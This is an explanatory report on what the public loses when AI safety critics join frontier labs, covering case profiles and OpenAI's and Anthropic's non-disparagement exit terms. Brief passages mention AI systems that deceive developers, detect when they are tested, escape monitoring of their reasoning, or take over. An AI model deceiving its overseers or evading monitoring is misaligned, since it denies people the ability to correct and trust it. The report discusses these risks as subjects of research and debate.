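# When AI safety critics join frontier labs: the effect on public criticism and independent expert testimony

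## What could the public lose when a critic of AI companies joins one?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI safety researchers study how these models could do serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, and how to prevent it. They work in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and the labs themselves. According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, those in the labs study how to make models do what people intend, write policies for releasing new systems, and guard the models against theft.

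Someone who has spent years at a nonprofit writing about the dangers of a lab's products may take a job at that lab, often in the hope of making the products safer. 80,000 Hours calls these jobs very hard to fill because they demand skill, experience and a detailed understanding of the risks. The few people who qualify are largely the same ones a parliamentary committee or newspaper would want to ask about the labs, so hiring one can leave fewer independent experts to consult.

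### The ties between a lab and its staff

Staff at technology companies commonly sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise a company, even with true or public facts. An engineer bound only by an NDA may publish an article calling her former employer reckless if she uses only public information, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid the article. The US federal *Speak Out Act* (2022) defines both kinds of clause, and its definition of non-disparagement covers negative statements with no exception for true ones. The Act limits such clauses only in disputes over sexual assault and harassment, so it does not protect an engineer who wants to raise concerns about a model.

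Equity also ties employees to a lab. Labs pay their staff partly in shares or share-like units, which are "vested" once the employee has earned them. Pay schemes often reward people for staying, at least in the first years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some staff leave later than they think they should, an effect known as "golden handcuffs". A company also has leverage over former employees if it can claw back their vested equity, meaning cancel it or take it back, or exclude them from a tender offer. A tender offer is an organised sale in which holders can turn equity into cash, and many wait for one because they cannot sell a private company's shares on a stock exchange. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms or lose their vested equity, according to Bullock and Arnold (2025).

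An independent expert has the technical knowledge to judge a lab's claims, does not work for a lab, and is not bound by contract to keep quiet about one. A professor with a grant from a lab can still meet this definition, though her listeners should know about the grant. Former employees fit it only partly, because an NDA may let them give their opinion of a company but not the facts behind it.

### Three losses

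When critics join AI labs, the public could hear less criticism of the labs, lawmakers and reporters could have fewer independent experts to advise them, and more of what anyone knows about the risks could become confidential. One of these losses can happen without the others. For example, if a lab hired a researcher who never spoke in public, the public would lose an independent adviser but hear no less criticism.

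*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is one of the fullest accounts of how such a move affects public criticism. Its author, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, had written about AI risk for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Before he joined Anthropic, they agreed that the company must approve what he publishes about his work there. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed of what he plans to write about AI. He still expected difficulties from social pressure, confidential information, lack of time, and the way the public receives a lab employee's opinions. Critics of such moves fear silence, but in the same essay he put the chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building destroys humanity's future at a double-digit percentage. However,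 Carlsmith was an established writer who negotiated before he started, and a junior researcher may not get the same terms.

He also suggests that when one company employs a large part of the safety community, people outside it may become less willing to speak out against it. They would be criticizing their friends, former colleagues and possible future employers.

Lawmakers and reporters need someone who can judge a technical claim, often at short notice, and who does not answer to the company that made it. A researcher who joins a lab knows as much as before, but a committee now has to discount their advice. It may still discount it somewhat after the researcher leaves. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and third-party evaluators (outside organisations that a lab lets test its models or inspect its practices) may worry about an applicant's history at a lab, especially if the applicant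 still owns a stake in it. Hiring critics also encourages people to defer to the labs. One researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) complained that everyone assumes the labs know what they are talking about because they "have the best scientists". Each prominent critic a lab hires adds to its expertise without making that assumption any safer.

Confidentiality is the hardest of the three to measure from outside. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes technology companies that restrict access to the data policymakers need while employing large research teams with no obligation to publish. A finding that a university researcher would have published can therefore remain confidential. Current and former lab employees made a similar complaint in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that the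 companies held substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, and had only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

A dispute in late 2026 shows how confidentiality can limit what a legislature learns. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems, access to internal data so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland,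 replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic would have kept this data secret even if every safety researcher had stayed in a university. But when a critic joins a lab, the outsiders who have to ask for such data lose someone who could interpret it, and that person joins the group that is not allowed to share it.

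### The case for going in

The opposing argument is that if this secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing what matters, someone who cares about the danger should work on the inside. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He was leaving for METR with an understanding of a lab that he could hardly have gained elsewhere. Carlsmith, who had written about frontier development from a distance, expected to "learn a ton" even if he did not stay. According to 80,000 Hours, insiders get access to stronger models, more computing power and more information, and have closer contact with decision-makers.

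A critic who joins a lab and comes to share its staff's views may have learned something or may just have been influenced by new friends, and 80,000 Hours allows for both. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), lab staff described first-hand experience of rapid progress, and one participant thought academics "less clued in" than many politicians. But participants at the labs also said that "deep believers" are the ones who tend to leave academia for a lab, and sceptics pointed to the labs' incentive to exaggerate for their investors.

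Insiders may also change what a company does. A commenter in the forum thread *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* argued that engineers take risks more seriously if they eat lunch with someone who is worried. The commenter added that an employee can leave a paper trail of objections or become a whistleblower (an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the press or the public). Speaking publicly can put this influence at risk. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Bagiński and Buteau, urged lab staff who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to say so openly. A Google DeepMind researcher replied that such a statement from him would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence at work. Another participant replied that policymakers remain unsure whether the danger is real partly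 because people at the labs never say the world would be better off without the race. Much of the disagreement is about whether raising objections inside a lab influences the lab more than public statements influence governments.

People who have left a lab can bring added authority to public criticism. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears of human extinction, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged within days. The heads of several labs called for a slowdown in the same days, so the resignation cannot explain the whole surge. Other former lab staff took their expertise into public work. *What should you do next?*, by 80,000 Hours, cites Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI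 Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. 80,000 Hours chose these two examples to encourage lab staff to use their leverage, and they don't show how many others left without doing similar work.

### A simple account of supply

Both sides are making claims about the same quantity, and a rough formula helps to see where they differ:

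supply of public criticism = people × knowledge × freedom to speak × willingness to speak

"People" is the number who follow the labs closely enough to comment. "Knowledge" is how much each can add to what the public already knows, with a well-informed outsider set at 1. "Freedom" is the share of that knowledge that contracts and the law allow a person to disclose, and "willingness" is the share of what is allowed that the person does disclose. Both range from 0 to 1. Fear, money, workload and friendships at the lab can all lower willingness. Attachment to the organisation itself has a less simple effect. The economist Albert Hirschman, who called it loyalty, argued that it makes people less likely to leave and more likely to complain in the hope of change. Because the terms are multiplied, the result is zero if any of them is zero, so an engineer who is barred from saying anything contributes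 nothing, however much they know.

In an invented example, ten outside critics each score 1 on knowledge, freedom and willingness, so together they supply 10 units of criticism a year, or 100 over ten years. In a second scenario, all ten join a lab and say nothing in public for two years. Two then resign and speak freely for the remaining eight years, while the other eight stay at the lab and remain silent. The two who resign speak for a total of 16 person-years (2 × 8). To supply the original 100 units, each would have to know 6.25 times as much as an outside critic (100 ÷ 16).

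If the silence lasts *s* years, the break-even figure is 100 ÷ (2 × (10 − *s*)). That figure doubles if NDAs cover half of what the people who leave know.

| Years of silence (invented example) | Break-even knowledge if leavers may tell everything | Break-even knowledge if NDAs cover half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 times an outsider's | 11.1 times |
| 2 | 6.25 times | 12.5 times |
| 5 | 10 times | 20 times |
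| 8 | 25 times | 50 times |

The starting assumptions overstate what outside critics contribute, because real critics do not score 1 on everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that researchers who test models in good faith fear that a lab will suspend their accounts or take legal action. The two-year figure falls from 6.25 to about 3.1 if the ten would have supplied only half as much from outside, or if newcomers immediately fill five of the ten empty places.

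A shorter horizon, by contrast, makes the plan to learn first and speak later look worse, so it looks worst to people who think there is least time. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any living human may arrive within a couple of years. If only the next three years matter, the ten would have supplied 30 units from outside, and two people who leave after two years would have one year each to match that. Each would need to know 15 times as much as an outsider.

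Whether six or fifteen times as much knowledge is plausible depends on the subject. An insider may know little more than a well-read outsider about the general argument that advanced AI is dangerous. But outsiders may know nothing about whether a company ran the safety test it promised, and then no number of them can replace one person who was there. The formula ignores this difference because it treats all criticism as interchangeable. It also leaves out the eight who stayed. If one of them stopped a dangerous release, the public benefited in a way that counting articles and interviews doesn't measure.

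### What would count as evidence

If the public loses out when critics join labs, those critics should publish less about the labs than they did before joining, and less than similar people who stayed outside. Most of those who later leave should remain quiet, and lawmakers and reporters should rely more on people whom the labs employ or fund. Comparing critics before and after joining could overstate the job's effect, because a critic who was already warming to a company is more likely to apply for a job there.

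Those who defend joining need examples of people who left labs and revealed things outsiders did not know, and of lawmakers or journalists who used that information. Their case would also be stronger if newcomers steadily filled the posts that critics left to join labs, or if a lab demonstrably changed decisions because an employee objected. Evidence of such changes is hard to collect because the records are usually confidential and the people best placed to describe their own influence have reason to overrate it.

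The public can't tell from a former critic's silence why she stopped criticizing AI companies. She may be bound by a contract, unwilling to embarrass her colleagues, or worried about her shares. She may also have changed her mind after seeing a lab from the inside. The Google DeepMind researcher asked his critics to remember that he might simply disagree with them before they concluded that he was corrupt.

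## Who has gone from outside safety work to a frontier lab, and why?

Nobody appears to publish a count of how many people move from safety nonprofits and government institutes to frontier labs. The closest statistics cover new AI PhDs from North American universities, 21% of whom went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI professors also rose eightfold after 2006.

The trend has since become less clear. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. Companies hired about as many in both years (280 and 288), but the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI uses these figures to challenge the story of a "brain drain" from universities. Only nine of the 2024 graduates went into government.

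The dip may already be over. Across all computing PhDs, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. Both sets of figures come from the association's annual Taulbee Survey, which has an average response rate of 73% among US institutions, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). In 2025, the departments that responded could not say what kind of job 578 of their 2,093 US graduates had taken.

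These numbers cover the labour market that safety organisations hire in, but they are weak evidence about critics. Graduates who join a bank and graduates who join OpenAI both count as "industry", and most new AI PhDs have never criticised a lab. Only roughly 1,100 people worked full time in AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research, so a few dozen moves could change who is available to advise a legislature without noticeably changing any national statistic.

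MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, could fill part of this gap. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years and says about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. That figure combines jobs at labs with jobs at nonprofits and government institutes. If MATS published the split for each year's fellows, we could see whether the labs are taking a growing share of new researchers.

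### Five people before and after

Without a count, the best evidence is the individual moves on record. The five people below are not a representative sample, since most are known because they explained their choice in public or their departure made the news.

| Person | Move | Public work before | Public statements since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, 2025 | Reports on how advanced AI might seek power or deceive its developers | Criticised all the labs, including Anthropic, as he joined; still writes independently |
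| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy to the Carnegie Endowment, later Anthropic | Essays on AI's importance and risks | Has discussed when he personally would stop development |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research to OpenAI | Research on misaligned AI | Signed a critical open letter after OpenAI dismissed him |
| Jasmine Wang | UK AI Security Institute to OpenAI, 2025 | Policy research; led a team at the institute | Coined a term that a staff petition took up; signed the same letter after her dismissal |
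| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind to Anthropic, 2025 | Research on security flaws in AI models | Criticised DeepMind's leadership as he left |

Carlsmith comes closest to being a critic who joined a lab, though his earlier reports were mostly about the dangers of the technology rather than any company's conduct. He was more specific in his essay about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that no lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction. He also thought it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than the company did. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Since then he has worked on the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, and he still writes independently on philosophy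 and the future, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*.

Before he moved to Anthropic, Karnofsky announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he would study which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to detect them early and how to guard against them. After the move, the interviewer Rob Wiblin asked him at what level of capability Anthropic would halt development and call on others to do the same. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay quoted his reply, in which he declined to speak for Anthropic but said what he would do if he ran a company. He would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of malice. If the signs were unclear, he would consider whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act or only invite ridicule. He was frank about his own views but did not say what Anthropic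 would do, as Wiblin had asked.

Balesni and Wang had been safety researchers, and their own career summaries mention no campaigning against companies. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, and was among the first to notice that models could tell when someone was testing them. Before they joined OpenAI, he, Wang and their colleague Tomek Korbak started a paper on "chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning how far people can detect bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They kept to the subject afterwards, and after OpenAI dismissed all three in October 2026, they urged the company in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* not to pursue any development that would make models harder to monitor.

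Carlini joined Anthropic from another lab, so the public lost a potential independent expert rather than an existing one. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he had also considered founding a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, and, briefly, applying for a university post. In 2026, during a dispute over US export controls on Anthropic's models, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted reports that Carlini was meeting the Commerce Department along with two of the company's managers. If Carlini had founded the nonprofit, officials could have asked him for an independent opinion of the company's case.

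None of the five is a clear example of someone who attacked the labs, joined one and then stopped speaking out. Their most pointed statements about particular companies came as they were joining or leaving a lab. We can't infer much from this about what they would have said in the years between, or about researchers who never explained themselves in public.

### Why they went

Carlsmith joined both to learn and to do the work itself. He thought his background in philosophy suited him to helping decide how very capable models should behave. He took seriously the objection that better instructions may not help much, because the most dangerous AIs would be those that ignore their instructions.

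Carlsmith also answered people who think no one should work for such a company. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, since a leading lab can share credible evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support regulation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. But his decision did not depend on this belief, and he thinks the safety researchers he knows at organisations he considers more harmful than Anthropic are right to be there. Others argue that anyone who wants to slow AI down should work from outside, because the labs have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith replied that a slowdown only gives people more time, and that someone still has to use it to learn how to make the systems safe.

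Carlini joined Anthropic for more practical reasons. He wanted to influence models before their release, and he thought he was better at doing technical work than at supervising it. He could also leave Anthropic after two months without harming anyone else, whereas he would have to stay at a nonprofit or university for at least two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time. This flexibility could make many people more likely to choose a lab, even if they think an independent organisation would do more good in the long run.

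### What they expected to be able to say

Carlini went to Anthropic partly to publish more freely. He wrote that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing hard for approval. After more than twenty hours of conversations with people at every level of Anthropic, he was fairly confident that the company shared his view that research on security flaws should be open. He acknowledged that he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. He withheld the details of his complaints about DeepMind because he saw no compelling public interest in them.

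Carlsmith had agreed in advance which of his writing Anthropic would have to approve. He said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from doing roughly the public writing he wanted to do. He did not feel obliged to defend the company or to speak up every time he disagreed with it.

Korbak and colleagues had relied more on custom. They wrote that at OpenAI they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company had encouraged them to draw on outside safety organisations. In their letter, they asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such organisations and where the limits are. A researcher might reasonably ask for this in writing before accepting a lab's offer.

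### How others replied

Many of the replies to Carlsmith were about money. One commenter asked why someone whose work could bear on whether a model is safe to release would accept equity that might lose much of its value if it were not. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said he would take the equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, and would reconsider as he learned more about the job. He noted that refusing it would not remove every bias, because employees may also hesitate to risk their salary by annoying people.

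An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that equity barely affected his decisions. He worried more about the influence of his social surroundings, his stable and prestigious job, and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Someone else pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

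Another commenter argued that the effect of equity depends on the audience. Colleagues may listen more closely to someone who stands to lose money alongside them. The public has trouble telling what is in a company's interest, and many people already assume that labs talk about extinction because it is good for business. If so, owning shares could help an employee persuade colleagues but make them a less convincing witness outside the company.

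Readers also challenged Carlsmith on politics. One reader thought that many Anthropic employees agreed with him about the danger, saw little sign of this in the company's lobbying, and suggested that the employees press its policy staff. Another asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Carlsmith said that he supported the right kind of global ban but wanted to think through the condition about public support, and that he might still sign. Someone at a university could have had the same hesitation, and working at a lab did not rule out signing, since several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so.

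### Movement the other way

Some people leave labs for public bodies. TIME's *Jade Leung* reports that Leung took a big pay cut in October 2023, when she left OpenAI for the British institute where Wang later led a team. She argued that a body representing the public should decide how to govern AI, rather than the companies that develop it.

Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the same institute. One reason he gave in *Why I joined AISI* was that coordination on AI is important and gets too few resources. About two years after joining, he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would found a nonprofit for alignment research. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff, who it says come from industry, academic and nonprofit labs. It also loses people to the companies, as Wang's move shows.

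Paul Christiano has gone further in this direction than most. He helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback and led alignment research at OpenAI. In 2021 he left and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His departure contributed to an outside evaluator, a government institute and public debate, but a tally of people entering and leaving labs would count it the same as the departure of someone who never spoke publicly again.

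### Why a fall in criticism is hard to interpret

Suppose that a researcher publishes six critical articles a year, joins a lab and then publishes two. The job looks responsible for the loss of four. But now suppose that a similar researcher who stayed outside also went from six to four, because the whole field had turned to other subjects. A better estimate of the job's effect subtracts the outsider's change from the joiner's:

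effect of the job = (2 − 6) − (4 − 6) = −2 articles a year

This calculation assumes that the two would have followed the same path if neither had joined, which is often doubtful. If the one who joined was already becoming more favorable to the labs, part of the remaining difference isn't due to the job either. The estimate can also be too small, because the lab's hiring may have made the outsider quieter too, and the subtraction leaves out that loss.

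The starting point also matters. Carlsmith was glad to have published many of his core views before he joined, and the move itself prompted a long essay about Anthropic. People rarely have a reason to write an essay like that twice, so almost any later year would look quiet next to 2025. He also expected to be busy. Carlini was hired to do technical research, and a safety researcher who used to write for the public may now write mostly for colleagues. The public hears less in both cases, even if no one has discouraged criticism.

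A steady number of articles would not settle the matter either, because an employee could go on warning about AI in general while dropping every remark about the employer. Comparing what the same person writes about their own company and about its rivals would be more informative. Lack of time, or a change of mind about AI as a whole, should reduce criticism of both. If someone who had criticised several labs equally stopped criticising only the one they joined, the job would be a more likely cause, though still not a certain one. Carlsmith wrote that he felt more comfortable working at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety, so he might have criticised it less than them wherever he worked.

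## What did OpenAI's and Anthropic's exit agreements forbid?

Until May 2024, most people who left OpenAI signed a contract that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to tell anyone that the contract existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or many.

Two reports on the news site Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms and what happened when someone resigned. On 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) described an exit agreement she had seen. Five days later, Vox published the documents themselves.

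### How people left OpenAI

OpenAI's power over departing staff came from documents it wrote long before they resigned. Employees often expected to earn more from equity, which they held as "units" in the company, than from salary. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the incorporation documents for the equity's holding company on 10 April 2023. Under these documents, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. OpenAI could also cancel all the vested units of anyone it dismissed, and it had complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

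A general release is a contract in which someone gives up legal claims against a company, such as a claim for unfair dismissal. Employers often pay severance in return for one. OpenAI's version also made the signer promise never to disparage the company or reveal the agreement. In return, OpenAI let them keep equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

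The clause forbade derogatory remarks to any outsider if made in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and anyone who broke it was liable for the damage. Beth Barnes of METR, who had signed, wrote in 2024 that she had assumed it could not cover true and reasonable criticism, and that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. Her lawyers later told her the agreement was probably unenforceable. Other signers had no such advice, and OpenAI gave them little time to get it.

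The equity documents allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven. One employee asked for another week and learned that the company required a signature within the original seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that failing to sign "could impact your equity".

Most people gave in. When one person refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped mentioning cancellation and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own his units but might have no way to sell them for years. This threat let OpenAI make the money depend on a signature while still truthfully saying that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

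Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the cancellation provision dated from 2019. Before then OpenAI was a nonprofit with no equity to cancel, though at least one employee from that period also signed a non-disparagement agreement on leaving.

### What Kokotajlo's refusal could have cost

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024 without signing the exit agreement. Time puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, which is an estimate because a private company's equity has no daily market price. Kokotajlo found it hard to value and guessed it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both estimates are right, losing it would have left the family with at most about $350,000 (15/85 × $2 million).

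His expected loss from refusing depended on how likely he thought OpenAI was to carry out its threat. At a 50% chance, the expected loss was $1 million, and at 10% it was $200,000. An employee with the same equity who valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI at $100,000 would have refused only if they thought the chance was below 5%. These figures understate the pressure, because few families would judge a gamble with most of their savings by its average outcome.

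Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit papers and so kept what he called his "freedom to speak up". The NDA he had signed when he joined still bound him, but he could say publicly that he had refused to sign the exit papers, and Piper cited him in her first report.

Kokotajlo may never have lost the money. Piper described him as having surrendered it, as he had expected from the papers. But OpenAI later said that it had cancelled no one's vested units, including those of people who had not signed. If so, Kokotajlo kept his. He had to decide before OpenAI gave any such assurance, though, and the threat had led most of his colleagues to sign without OpenAI having to carry it out.

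The threat was also greatest for some of the people the public had most reason to hear from. Long-serving employees usually knew more about the company, and they stood to lose more by refusing to sign because they had usually earned more equity.

### Six days in May 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in the same week as the first report. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and other former staff stayed silent, which added to speculation about what had happened. On 17 May, Piper published her account of the exit agreement. A spokesperson responded that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her this was a change from the policy as they understood it. The spokesperson replied "This statement reflects reality" when she asked whether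 the policy had changed.

Altman acknowledged the next day that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote on X that OpenAI had never used it and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted.

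The documents that followed on 22 May made Altman's account harder to believe. He had signed the incorporation papers that gave OpenAI its power over equity. Kwon and the vice-president in charge of personnel had signed a separation letter stating the 60-day rule, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that Altman apparently knew about the terms. His signature does not prove that, since executives often sign long documents without reading every clause. But these terms appeared in several passages, and senior colleagues had signed letters that relied on them. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress they had caused but did not directly answer.

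In a memo to former employees on 23 May, seen by CNBC, OpenAI promised never to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce non-disparagement terms or terms against recruiting its staff. A spokesperson said OpenAI would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and was "incredibly sorry" for not doing so sooner.

OpenAI has consistently denied cancelling any vested equity, and no former employee is known to have shown otherwise. It did not deny that its exit papers contained that threat. Its promises of 23 May did not cover tender offers. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had excluded people from them or planned to, a spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". But the threat had depended on whether someone signed the exit papers, not on where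 they worked next.

### Who remained bound?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees from these clauses. The company made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. It did not say how many people had such an agreement.

Mutual agreements are more likely to go to people with enough standing to negotiate. The reporter who broke the story later wrote that the only people she knew of who had signed since 2019 and not been released were those with mutual agreements. She included Sutskever in that group, and probably Anthropic's leaders, because several of them had come from OpenAI. If she was right, the people still bound include some who helped run OpenAI and some who now lead its main competitor. They are among the few who could compare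 how the two companies make decisions about safety.

Some of the releases were also incomplete. An employee from OpenAI's nonprofit years received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but, as they read it, not the ban on mentioning the agreement. They had to ask OpenAI for permission before telling anyone about the release, and the company gave it. Barnes was unsure whether her own email was legally binding, because the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides.

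Outsiders listed more than 500 former staff who might have signed exit agreements. By the start of June 2024, only five had publicly reported being released. Some people suspected that OpenAI had quietly left out its most prominent critics, especially as some of those listed now worked on AI policy or safety testing. The low count is weak evidence of this, because most people have little reason to announce their release. But someone who advises a government on AI companies does, because officials need to know whether their adviser is free to criticise all of those companies.

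### Anthropic's severance agreements

Soon afterwards, Anthropic faced a similar accusation. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in mid-2024 that he had private information about Anthropic's agreements and was confident the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive never to say anything bad about it or reveal that they had agreed to this.

Several people replied that they had signed no such agreement. The denials from current staff were weak evidence, because OpenAI's employees had not seen its exit papers until they left. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish answered for the company in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States.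 He said the company had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka objected that the ones he knew of clearly forbade it. When pressed, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, which came close to conceding Habryka's main allegation. Another commenter asked why Anthropic had not disclosed its own practice when the news about OpenAI broke.

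Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one of the concealed agreements, asked whether Anthropic would still enforce them on subjects other than safety. Anthropic then released him from his entire agreement, but he noted that its position on other former staff was still unclear. McCandlish had also written that the company would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

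Anthropic's agreements were secret, like OpenAI's, but employees who refused to sign them lost only the severance offered in return for not criticising the company. They kept everything they had already earned. Employees in Kokotajlo's position who refused OpenAI's terms risked losing $2 million that they already thought of as theirs. Severance also usually goes to people who are dismissed or laid off, while OpenAI made its demand of people who resigned as well.

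This difference matters less for the public. Habryka thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad, because listeners cannot allow for a promise they do not know about. Someone who has just lost a job may also find $50,000 hard to refuse. But OpenAI's terms probably silenced more people, because they applied to ordinary resignations and put much larger sums at risk. Nobody has published how many people signed at either company, so this comparison is based only on the terms.

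Anthropic has since added its promise to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The 2026 version rules out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement Anthropic does offer must leave people free to raise these concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

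Anthropic's policy still allows it to buy silence on other subjects, such as how it treats its staff. Some criticism would be hard to classify. For example, a former employee might accuse the company of lobbying to weaken a safety law, and Anthropic could regard that as a political complaint rather than a safety concern. The company can also change the policy, although it has promised to publish any new version by the date it takes effect.

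### Terms at the main labs in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of current terms. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, asked companies whether their employment, separation or settlement agreements could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. It also scored companies on whether they explicitly exempt safety-related whistleblowing from NDAs and non-disparagement agreements.

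| Lab | What is known about non-disparagement terms | Score for exempting safety reports (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None, except in mutual agreements | 7 |
| Anthropic | Any clause must allow people to raise safety concerns and reveal the clause | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Appears to have answered that it uses no terms that could deter safety disclosures | 9 |
| Meta | The institute criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement | 0 |
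| xAI | No public whistleblowing policy | 0 |

The institute based these scores on what companies had written down or told it, and gave zero where it found no information. xAI's zero therefore doesn't show that it silences people who leave. The company did not answer the 2026 survey, and what its departing staff sign is unknown. Google DeepMind can still require former employees to keep technical secrets, even if its answer is accurate and none of its contracts deters anyone from raising a safety concern.

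Meta's case shows that written whistleblowing policies are not enough. The Future of Life Institute considered parts of Meta's policy reasonable but found that the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Employees deciding whether to speak may learn more from how the company treated the last person who did than from its published policy.

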